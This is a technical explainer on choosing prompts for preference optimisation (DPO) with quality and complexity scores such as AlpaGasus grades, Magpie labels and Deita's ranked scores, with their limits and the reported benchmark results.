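# Using quality and complexity scores for prompts to select preference data

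## What preference training needs from a prompt

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Two shorter stages then turn it into an assistant. The first, instruction tuning, is supervised training on prompts that each have one target response. Preference optimisation usually follows, using prompts that each have two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

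Prompts are easy to collect. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, contains about a million, but a fair number open with nonsense or a fragment of code. Instruction-tuning researchers therefore began to score their examples and train on a small, high-scoring subset. AlpaGasus uses ratings from a language model, and Deita uses learned scores for complexity and quality. Practitioners now apply the same kinds of scores to prompts for preference optimisation. Whether this works depends on what a prompt contributes to preference optimisation, which differs from what it contributes to instruction tuning.

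### One response or two

Instruction tuning trains a model on a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, which can come from a person or a stronger model. Training raises the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that the model assigns to the response, token by token. If the response is a good answer to a sensible prompt, the example is probably worth having. A rating of the prompt and response together covers everything that enters the loss.

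Preference data has one more part. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, an example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$: the prompt, the chosen ("winning") response and the rejected ("losing") response. The older way of training on such triples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model, which gives each response a number that predicts human preference, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually abbreviated to DPO, that trains on the pairs directly. Its loss is

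$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(u)\right], \qquad u = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the same model saved after instruction tuning. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference. The implicit reward $\hat r(y)$ measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under the reference model. The difference $u$ is the implicit reward margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

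The derivation contains a step that matters for anyone who wants to score prompts. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The model that best meets this goal has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

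where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model and $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt and on nothing else. They then assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. More generally, if a prompt adds the same amount to the reward of every response, that amount has no effect on the preferences or on the optimal model. So DPO gives a prompt no credit for being good in itself. The prompt matters through the two texts that it elicits and through the difference between them.

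### How much a pair teaches

The gradient of the loss, which fixes the direction and size of each training update, makes this more concrete. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, write it as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-u)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right].$$

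The part in round brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ weights the whole pair. If training has not yet moved the two responses apart, the margin $u$ is zero and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 1/(1+1) = 0.50$. At $u = 3$, the weight is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the weight at zero margin. A pair that the model orders the wrong way round, at $u = -3$, has a weight of about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

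At the first step of training, the model and its reference are normally identical, so $u$ is zero and every pair in the dataset has a weight of 0.50, however trivial it is. Pairs differ in how quickly the margin grows. Lee and colleagues argue that when the rejected response is plainly bad, the model soon reaches a large margin on the pair, which then adds little for the rest of training. Because $u$ can't be measured before training begins, they reason from the scores of a separate reward model. This requires assuming, as they state, that those scores preserve the relevant order and the trend in the margins of the implicit rewards.

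### Pairs from the model's own responses

Human annotators once supplied most of the comparisons. A common recipe now needs no annotator at all. Sample $N$ responses to each prompt from the model that is about to be trained (on-policy responses), score all of them with a reward model, and take the two extremes:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y_i} r(x, y_i).$$

The reward gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, which filters prompts by the responses they elicit, call this way of building pairs best-versus-worst pairing and credit it to *West-of-N* (2024), which used the pairs to train reward models. The number of responses sampled per prompt varies. Yu and colleagues draw 64 in their main experiments, *BEACON* (2025) describes a version with 16, and many projects use only five. Online DPO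 repeats the procedure throughout training with new responses each time because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pairs written by an older model come to look nothing like the text that the current model produces.

*BEACON* adds a rule that drops a prompt from a round if all 16 responses to it earn the same reward, since there is then no better or worse response to learn from.

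*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how large the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be, using two Llama-3-8B models and two Mistral-7B models. The researchers first raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 while keeping the conventional rule of pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. Performance fluctuated or fell. More samples improve the chosen response but also push the rejected one further into the tail. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. The researchers then picked responses at seven fixed positions in each prompt's reward distribution and trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. In most cases, the best pairing was a response two standard deviations above the mean with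 one two standard deviations below it. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate (the share of comparisons won against a reference model, adjusted statistically for response length) of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the conventional rule. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for wide gaps, which is that DPO converges faster on pairs whose rewards and whose probabilities under the current model both differ by a large and consistent margin. But faster convergence does not necessarily produce a better model. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the highest-versus-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked but performed worse than a less extreme choice, which they suspect is due to overfitting.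 Preference training therefore seems to need a prompt that yields at least one response worth imitating and another that is clearly worse but still a real attempt, plus a reward model that ranks the two correctly.

### Usefulness, and the benchmarks that measure it

The usefulness of a prompt is how much training on it improves the model, compared with training on a randomly drawn prompt. Nobody can measure that for one prompt, because a single pair barely moves a model. The practical version concerns a set. Train on the selected subset $S$, train again in the same way on a random subset $R$ of the same size, and take the difference in benchmark score $M$, averaged over several random draws:

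$$U(S) = M(S) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[M(R)\right], \qquad |R| = |S|.$$

$R$ is the matched random control. Weaker comparisons are common and can mislead. Beating the untrained model shows very little, as Xiao and colleagues report that none of their pairings, even the poor ones, left a model worse than its starting point. Matching a model trained on the full pool is not decisive either. Yu and colleagues observe that validation scores climb steeply as the number of prompts grows and then level off, so a random subset might have matched the full pool too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) has a clean design, although it selects pairs rather than prompts. It fixes the prompt pool, the starting model, the method of generating responses and the training budget, and varies only the selection strategy and the judge (a language model prompted to rate a prompt, a response or both). A separate judge does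 the final evaluation.

A subset can also be less useful than expected from its individual prompts, because a second copy of an excellent prompt adds less than the first. Scoring prompts one at a time doesn't account for this redundancy.

For $M$, much of the research uses one or more of three benchmarks. One is AlpacaEval 2, the source of the percentages from Xiao and colleagues above. The model under test and GPT-4 Turbo both answer 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark's length-controlled win rate. This rate comes from a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers, with the length term then set to zero.

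*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts drawn from questions that users typed into the public voting site Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo helped to choose the prompts by counting how many of seven qualities, including specificity and complexity, each one had. Li and colleagues discarded any prompt with fewer than six.

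*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 1,024 tasks from WildChat. Language models rated the difficulty of the candidate tasks, and Lin and colleagues removed those that every model rated easy. For the main single-response metric, GPT-4 Turbo works through a checklist written for the task, then grades the response from 1 to 10.

A language model judges all three benchmarks. Their rankings of different models agree well with human votes. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Usefulness, however, depends on a finer comparison, between two copies of one model trained on two subsets of the same pool. In addition, a filter that favours complex, specific prompts makes the training set resemble Arena-Hard, whose prompts a language model picked for the same qualities. A gain over random selection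 on that benchmark may therefore be real but partly due to this resemblance.

### What a score takes as input

The term "quality score" is ambiguous because it can refer to a score for the prompt alone, the prompt with one response, or the prompt with both responses. Yu and colleagues sort existing filters into these three groups. Using a judge to rate a prompt's usefulness requires only the prompt, as does counting its topics and intentions. AlpaGasus and instruction-following difficulty both score a prompt with one response. Instruction-following difficulty is a model's loss on the response given the prompt, divided by its loss on the response alone. To apply either method to preference data, researchers have to decide which response to score, and Yu and colleagues use the chosen one. Computing the reward gap requires both responses, as does measuring how many words they share.

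The argument for reusing a prompt score from instruction tuning is that an unclear prompt spoils every response to it. Suppose a user writes "make it shorter" and forgets to paste the text. One sampled response asks for the text, another invents a paragraph and trims it, and a third explains how to write concisely. A reward model will rank these responses, but the ranking has little to do with skill. Yu and colleagues expect such prompts to yield worse and more variable responses, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses the same reasoning to clean its own pairs.

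Lee and colleagues tested part of the idea by sorting 1,500 instructions into high, middle and low quality, using rubric scores for the instruction itself that covered clarity, completeness, answerability and four other criteria. They then sampled responses from Llama-3-8B and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and the worst responses were better for high-quality instructions. Yu and colleagues expect bad prompts to produce more variable responses, which fits this result only if a bad prompt lowers the worst response more than the best. The result is decent evidence that a prompt's rating carries information about the pair, but it concerns rewards, not what the model learns from training on the pair. The link also looks much weaker in another analysis by Lee and colleagues, where they rewrote instructions and compared the gain on each criterion with the gain in reward. No correlation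 exceeded 0.10, and those for specificity and completeness were close to zero.

The first argument against using these scores to select preference data is that a prompt can score well even when its responses barely differ in quality. Lin and colleagues quote "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example of an easy AlpacaEval task. A judge of clarity would give this prompt full marks. But a competent model will answer "Canberra" in all 64 samples, so the highest- and lowest-rewarded responses are likely to differ only in phrasing or length.

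A prompt can also be too hard for preference training with on-policy pairs, because the chosen response is only the best of the model's own attempts. If all the attempts fail, DPO raises the probability of one wrong answer relative to another. In instruction tuning, a hard prompt can come with an expert's answer, which gives the model something better than its own work to imitate. A complexity score is computed from the text of the prompt, so it does not depend on whether the model can solve the task.

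A score for the prompt, or for the prompt with the chosen response, doesn't depend on the rejected response, which might be a refusal, a page of repetition or an answer nearly as good as the chosen one. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) points out that the rejected response in noisy preference data may be of high quality, and that training a model to unlearn it can degrade performance. The paper also finds that this problem does not arise when a strong reward model supplies accurate preferences, so how much harm this does depends on the labels as well as the prompt.

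## Rating quality with a language model

The most direct way to get a quality score is to ask a language model for one. Two methods from instruction tuning do this, each with instructions that fit on half a page. AlpaGasus shows the model a prompt together with its response, while Magpie shows it only the prompt. The difference matters for preference data because a common way to build that data is to discard the original response and sample new ones.

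### AlpaGasus

Researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, an early open instruction-tuned model, on 52,002 triplets of an instruction, an input and a response. The instruction and input together make up the prompt. For example, the instruction might be to classify an item as animal or vegetable, and the input might be "Banana". An older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, wrote the responses, and some of them are wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to remove the bad triplets without paying people to read them all.

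For each triplet, ChatGPT received the instruction, the input and the response, with a request to rate the "accuracy" of the response on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave the score on the first line and an explanation below it. If $V$ is the full dataset and $G(x)$ is the grade of triplet $x$, the selected subset is

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the cut-off. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ at 4.5 after looking at a histogram of the grades. That left 9,229 triplets, a little under 18% of the total.

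They then trained LLaMA, Meta's base model, on this subset with Alpaca's own script and settings, at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with Alpaca's on 730 instructions from four test sets. It was given each pair of answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The models trained on 9,229 triplets did better than Alpaca on all four test sets at both sizes. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 of the instructions. By majority vote they preferred the new model 63 times and Alpaca 33 times, with 64 ties.

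As a matched control, Chen and colleagues also trained models on 9,229 random triplets, but they drew one random sample rather than several. GPT-4 again preferred the models trained on the selected triplets. These models also scored higher than those trained on random triplets on four benchmarks that need no judge: BBH (reasoning), DROP (reading comprehension), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The table shows the selected subset's lead in points, with a minus sign where it trails.

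| Benchmark | Lead over random 9k, 7B | Lead over random 9k, 13B | Lead over all 52k, 7B | Lead over all 52k, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 1.87 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| DROP | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| HumanEval | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| MMLU | 1.85 | 1.14 | −2.08 | −1.77 |

The selected triplets beat the random ones in all eight comparisons, but some margins are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 0.6-point gap is one problem. On MMLU, the full dataset still beats the selected subset by about two points at both sizes.

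A looser cut-off of 4.0 kept about 39,000 triplets, and the resulting model beat the original Alpaca on two of the four test sets but showed no advantage on the others. Training on random samples of 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 triplets gave a worse model than training on all of them. The benefit therefore came from removing poor triplets rather than from shrinking the dataset.

The filter also changed the mix of topics as a side effect. It removed 88% of the triplets that mention Java, Python, C++ or C#, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82% of triplets overall. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage over Alpaca in coding, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this disproportionate loss of coding examples.

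### When the response lowers the grade

ChatGPT grades the whole triplet, including the response. In the banana example, the prompt is fine, but the response in the dataset is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable", and ChatGPT gave the triplet a 2.0. It gave a 5.0 to another triplet, which has a true-or-false question on whether the capital of France is London and a correct one-line response. Someone using these grades to choose prompts for preference training would lose the usable banana prompt and keep the London question, which a competent model answers correctly every time.

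Another research group later had GPT-4 write new responses to the Alpaca instructions. When Chen and colleagues graded this version with ChatGPT, using the same cut-off of 4.5, 13,721 triplets passed, about 50% more than with the original responses. Because the instructions were the same, the increase must come from the new responses, apart from any run-to-run variation in ChatGPT's grades.

This is a serious limitation if the pairs will come from on-policy responses, because the old response affects which prompts are selected but is never used in training. An AlpaGasus grade makes more sense when the graded response will be the chosen response in the pair.

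### Coarse scores and ties

To test whether the method depends on ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues repeated the filtering with Anthropic's Claude 2. About 8,000 triplets passed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the model trained on the full dataset on three of the four test sets and clearly beat one trained on 8,000 random triplets. The approach therefore works with at least two graders.

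The scores themselves looked different, however. The grading prompt sets the ends of the scale but not the size of the steps. ChatGPT used steps of 0.5, while Claude 2 used steps of 1 and gave 41,576 of the triplets, or 80%, the same score. A cut-off must keep or drop all triplets with the same score, so no cut-off on Claude 2's scores would produce a subset of 20,000.

Half-steps help less than one might expect, because graders use only a few of them. In the version with GPT-4's responses, ChatGPT gave 11 triplets a 5.0, 13,710 a 4.5 and 27,124 a 4.0. Cut-offs of 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 therefore select 11, 13,721 and 40,845 triplets, and no cut-off gives a size in between. To get exactly 20,000, one could take every triplet graded 4.5 or above and choose the other 6,279 at random from those graded 4.0. Almost a third of the subset would then be chosen at random from tied triplets, which reduces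 any advantage the grades have over random selection. Taking the tied triplets in file order is worse, since datasets often group examples by source or topic.

Chen and colleagues suggest a wider scale as the remedy but did not test one. It may not be enough, because a judge that uses only four of eleven values could easily use only six of a hundred.

### Magpie labels for the prompt alone

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, needed a different kind of score because a language model had written their prompts. In a chat model's input, fixed formatting marks the start of each user message. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct only this formatting, and the model, which continues whatever text it receives, wrote a user message. Repeating this produced 3 million prompts from the 8-billion-parameter version and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then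 labelled every prompt for quality and difficulty without seeing a response.

The quality label covers clarity, specificity and coherence, and the judge's instructions define each level:

| Input quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very poor | Unclear, vague or incoherent, with essential information missing |
| Poor | Somewhat unclear or short of important details, and in need of significant clarification |
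| Average | Moderately clear and specific, though some information may be missing |
| Good | Clear, specific and mostly well formed, with enough context to show what the user wants |
| Excellent | Very clear and specific, with everything needed for a full response |

The difficulty label runs from very easy to very hard. The judge writes down what the user wants and what knowledge the task requires, then chooses a level. The levels are not defined, so what counts as hard depends on the judge. The label is a complexity score and is unrelated to instruction-following difficulty, despite the similar name.

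The quality and difficulty labels can change in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes generation more random, the average quality of the prompts fell slightly and their average difficulty rose.

Evidence that the labels improve training is limited, mostly because Xu and colleagues combined them with other filters. In one test, they trained Llama-3-8B on 300,000 filtered examples from the 70-billion-parameter model's data. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.08%, compared with 21.65% for 300,000 unfiltered examples and 24.16% for the full million. But the filter required only average prompt quality or better and ignored difficulty. It also removed repeated prompts, dropped responses with very low rewards and kept the longest remaining responses, and any of these steps could explain the gain.

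A stricter filter on the smaller model's data required good quality, at least medium difficulty, and similar extra conditions. With this filter, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.99% to 22.66%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 15.8% to 14.9%. Xu and colleagues also compared six filter designs on the larger model's data. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23.20% to 25.15%, with standard deviations of about 1.3 points, and no design was best on every benchmark.

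### The labels on Tulu and SmolTalk

Magpie's prompts all come from language models. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) applied the labels to Tulu and SmolTalk, two large public instruction-tuning datasets that mix synthetic prompts with some from real users. Tulu has about 940,000 examples and leans towards mathematics and code, while SmolTalk has about 1.1 million, mostly multi-turn conversations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one that labelled Magpie, assigned the labels.

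The language model labeled more than 80% of the prompts in both datasets good or excellent, and about 10% poor or very poor. The quality label is therefore mostly useful for removing the worst prompts from data that has already been cleaned, and does little to rank the rest.

In single-turn examples, better prompts had better responses. Djuhera and colleagues measured response quality as a reward model's score for the dataset's response minus its score for a reference model's response to the same prompt. The subtraction removes any fixed amount that a prompt adds to the score of every response, so the result does not just reflect higher scores for clear prompts. This is mildly encouraging for preference data, because DPO also trains on a difference between two responses. But the two responses here come from different models, and a large difference between them does not guarantee a large difference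 between two samples from the same model.

The pattern disappeared in multi-turn conversations, where a vague opening often led to a good response because the user clarified the request later. A filter based only on the first message would discard these conversations.

The judge labelled about half of Tulu hard and another 8% very hard. These difficulty labels, however, barely correlated with input quality or with the reward of the response. Part of the reason may be that the labels vary little, since about half the prompts share one difficulty label and most have one of two quality labels. Either way, one label can't replace the other. Djuhera and colleagues left difficulty out of their selection because of this result, which seems hasty. A label unrelated to quality could still help identify useful prompts, and testing this requires training on prompts selected by difficulty.

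They did test selection by quality. From samples of about 100,000 examples each of Tulu and SmolTalk, they kept about 80,000 examples: single-turn ones with an excellent prompt and an above-median reward, and multi-turn ones with an excellent prompt and the top response score. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this selection averaged 48.33 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 48.07 when trained on the Tulu sample and 48.88 when trained on the SmolTalk sample. Its HumanEval score was lower than with either sample. As with AlpaGasus, the filter ignored topic but still changed the mix of prompts. The share of information-seeking prompts fell to 12%, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk.

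Adding 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, under slightly looser thresholds, raised the average to 48.55. Applying the same recipe to the full datasets gave 808,000 examples and an average of 51.62, against 51.38 for all of SmolTalk and 50.32 for all of Tulu. Reaching the same performance with less data is useful, but each comparison set comes from a single source. A random mixture of Tulu and SmolTalk at the same size would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of mixing. Djuhera and colleagues also ran DPO on the trained models, and their mixture stayed ahead, but they had used the labels to select the instruction-tuning data, not the preference prompts.

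### Writing a judge prompt

The most important choice is whether to show the judge a response. The scores below are invented to illustrate this. The vague prompt is "Help me with my presentation." The precise one is "Outline a ten-minute talk for five regional sales managers. Sales rose 4% overall but fell 9% in the north after a warehouse closed. Use six slides, each with a title and one talking point."

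| Invented scores | Input quality (prompt only) | Difficulty (prompt only) | Accuracy with a good response | Accuracy with a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | Poor | Easy | 4.5 (asks about topic and audience) | 2.5 (makes up a topic) |
| Precise prompt | Excellent | Medium | 4.5 (six slides, figures correct) | 2.5 (claims that northern sales rose) |

The prompt-only labels differ by row, and the accuracy grades differ by column. With a cut-off of 4.5, an AlpaGasus-style filter could keep the vague prompt and drop the precise one, depending on the response paired with each. When prompts are selected before their responses are sampled, the judge should see only the prompt, except in a conversation, where it also needs the earlier turns to make sense of the latest request.

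When Chen and colleagues replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the grading prompt and left the rest unchanged, only about 2,000 triplets scored 4.5 or higher, compared with 9,229 before. The model trained on this smaller subset still beat one trained on a random subset of the same size on all four test sets, and one trained on the full dataset on three. A judge may also grade on something other than the stated criterion. In Dolly, a dataset of human-written examples, ChatGPT gave a correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature 4.0 for accuracy, explaining that more information or examples would have helped. The definition therefore fell below the cut-off because it was short. Reading a few dozen of the judge's explanations is a good way to check what a score measures before relying on it.

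Defined levels such as Magpie's are easier to check than bare numbers, because a person can read the definition and disagree with the label. However, having only five levels produces many ties. The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the score, as in AlpaGasus, can't influence it. The Magpie difficulty prompt has the judge describe the task first, so the analysis may affect the label.

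Averaging several ratings of the same example reduces random variation. If repeated ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Four ratings therefore halve the noise but need four times as many calls to the judge, which would be about 208,000 for Alpaca. Averaging also breaks some ties, because the mean of four half-step ratings can fall on steps of 0.125. It does not help if the judge runs at temperature zero, where repeated ratings are nearly identical, and it does not remove a constant bias, such as one towards long responses.

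Different judges also use the same scale differently. Xu and colleagues had a second model, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, relabel the prompts from the smaller Llama model, and it rated both their quality and their difficulty higher than Llama-3-8B had. They took this as a sign that the dataset's quality holds up under another annotator. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar difference between larger models. On samples of 30,000 from each dataset, Qwen2-72B labelled far more prompts excellent than Llama-3.3-70B did. They called this a bias and chose Llama. Neither interpretation follows from the distributions alone. Llama's wider spread makes it the more practical filter because it leaves fewer ties at the top, but that doesn't make its labels more accurate. Checking the judges against human labels on a few hundred prompts would be a better way to choose between them. Until then, a cut-off such as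 "good or better" applies only to the judge it was set for, and a new judge needs a new one.

The program that collects the scores will also be unable to read some of the judge's output. Djuhera and colleagues added a worked example to the judge's instructions and wrote a more tolerant parser, which together cut such errors by up to 15%. They still lost about 3% of Tulu and 2% of SmolTalk. Long conversations had been especially prone to failure, so anyone who drops the unlabelled examples should check that they are not mostly of one kind.

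## Scoring complexity with Deita and InsTag

Deita and InsTag, two methods from instruction tuning, give finer complexity scores than Magpie's five difficulty levels. Deita uses a small model trained on prompts that ChatGPT ranked side by side, and InsTag counts the different intentions in a prompt. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a benchmark of post-training datasets, still includes Deita's complexity score among its metrics.

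### Ranking rewritten prompts

Liu, Zeng and colleagues built Deita's complexity scorer from 2,000 random Alpaca examples (*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, 2023). ChatGPT made each prompt harder in five successive rewrites, each starting from the previous version. The rewriting techniques were adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, and asking for more reasoning steps. The instructions allowed 10 to 20 extra words per rewrite. This produced six versions of each prompt, including the original, or 12,000 in total.

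Next, ChatGPT ranked all six versions of each prompt together by difficulty and complexity, scoring each from 1 to 5, or 6 if the question was too complex for it to answer. Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMA-1 7B to predict these scores from the prompt. This keeps the cost down, because ChatGPT handles only the 2,000 seed examples and the small model scores the rest of the data.

A judge that scores one prompt at a time has nothing to compare it with and tends to give most prompts similar scores. Liu and colleagues show four versions of a seed prompt that asks for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals. ChatGPT scored them 8, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10 when it rated them separately, but 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it rated them together. When ChatGPT is given all the versions at once, it can identify requirements that one has and another lacks, and the request for a ranking discourages ties.

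However, scores that are further apart are not necessarily more accurate. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, tested side-by-side scoring on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They grouped the English questions by score and measured how well the groups matched the questions' education levels, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Scoring the questions in batches of five instead of singly raised agreement from 0.27 to 0.42. But the scores were hardly better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, rising from 0.62 to 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

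Comparison does not always help, either. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) had four models judge the effort that software tasks would take. The models were right 56% to 63% of the time when asked to compare two tasks, and 59% to 74% of the time when they scored each task separately and the scores were then compared. Separate scoring was better for all four models. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews results more favourable to comparison and suggests it as an alternative where direct scoring works poorly.

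Another weakness of Deita's version is that ChatGPT only compares a prompt with rewrites of itself. A 5 for a birthday wish mostly means that it looked harder than the other versions of that wish. A version of a calculus problem can also get a 5, and the small model has to learn from both as if they were equally complex. Davidson and colleagues avoid this by mixing unrelated questions in each batch. They put every question in several batches and use the results to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on their games against different opponents.

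### The quality scorer

Deita scores response quality with the same method. The prompt stays fixed while ChatGPT rewrites the response five times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. ChatGPT then ranks the six responses, and a second LLaMA-1 7B model learns to predict their scores from the prompt and response together. The prompt is included because quality depends partly on whether the response answers it, but the score rates the response.

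This procedure can easily reward length. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks for the title of a book about a political movement. A one-sentence answer gets a 2, and longer versions that describe and praise the book get a 3, a 4 and a 5. The version that got a 4 leaves out the first half of the title, which the version that got a 3 includes. ChatGPT gave all four a 4.5 when it rated them separately, which is arguably fairer to the short answer.

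### From two scores to a subset

Deita multiplies the complexity score $c$ by the quality score $q$:

$$s(x) = c(x)\,q(x).$$

It sorts the pool by $s$ and goes down the list, adding an example to the subset $S$ only if it is not too similar to anything already there. To measure similarity, it uses LLaMA-1 13B to turn each example into a vector $h(x)$, called an embedding. The rule is to add $x$ if

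$$\max_{x' \in S} \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x')}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x')\rVert} < \tau,$$

with $\tau = 0.9$. Selection stops when $S$ reaches its intended size.

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Liu and colleagues call the quantity a distance, but they keep an example when it is below the threshold. If it were a true distance, that rule would keep near-duplicates and reject unusual examples, so the formula above uses similarity, which is presumably what they meant.

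The next table shows the rule step by step for a subset of three. The scores are invented, and the vectors have two dimensions instead of thousands.

| Example | $c$ | $q$ | $s$ | Vector | Highest similarity to a kept example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School trip plan with a budget and dietary needs | 5 | 5 | 25 | (4, 3) | None kept yet | Keep |
| Almost the same plan for another school | 5 | 4 | 20 | (3, 4) | 0.96 | Drop |
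| Repair of a short Python function | 3 | 6 | 18 | (0, 5) | 0.60 | Keep |
| Number theory proof with a wrong answer | 6 | 2 | 12 | (5, 0) | 0.80 | Keep |
| Capital of Australia | 1 | 6 | 6 | (−3, 4) | Not checked | Subset full |

All the vectors have length 5, so the similarity between the two school trips is $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. That is above 0.9, so the second trip drops out despite having the second-highest score.

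The proof has the highest complexity score but ranks fourth because its answer is bad. As with AlpaGasus grades, this is a drawback when choosing prompts for on-policy pairs, so the ranking should ignore $q$ in that case.

Deita scores the complexity of each turn in a conversation separately and adds up the scores. Four simple turns that score 2 each therefore total 8, which is more than the maximum of 6 for a single prompt. Ranking by this total favours long conversations, even when none of their requests is hard.

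### Comparing the measures

Liu and colleagues tested complexity measures on two pools of data. The stronger pool had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, all used to train good open models. The weaker pool had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. For each measure, they trained LLaMA-1 13B on the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and evaluated it on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

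| Complexity measure | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Prompt length | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Perplexity of the response | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| InsTag tag count | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| ChatGPT rating each prompt alone, 50,000 examples | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Nodes in a tree of the prompt's meaning, 50,000 examples | 5.65 | 4.82 |
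| Deita complexity, 50,000 examples | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Deita complexity, full pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the response is under the untrained model. It performed poorly because high-perplexity examples tended to have very short responses.

Deita's score did best on both full pools. The rows marked 50,000 use a random subset of each pool, because scoring everything with ChatGPT would have cost too much. On these subsets, Deita beat ChatGPT ratings of individual prompts by about 0.6 points for one pool and 0.4 for the other, which supports rating prompts side by side. But on the stronger pool's subset, Deita scored 5.73, slightly below random selection.

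One possible reason is that 6,000 examples are the top 12% of 50,000 but the top 2% of 300,000. If the score is only useful for picking a very small fraction of a dataset, it may do little for preference datasets, many of which have tens of thousands of prompts.

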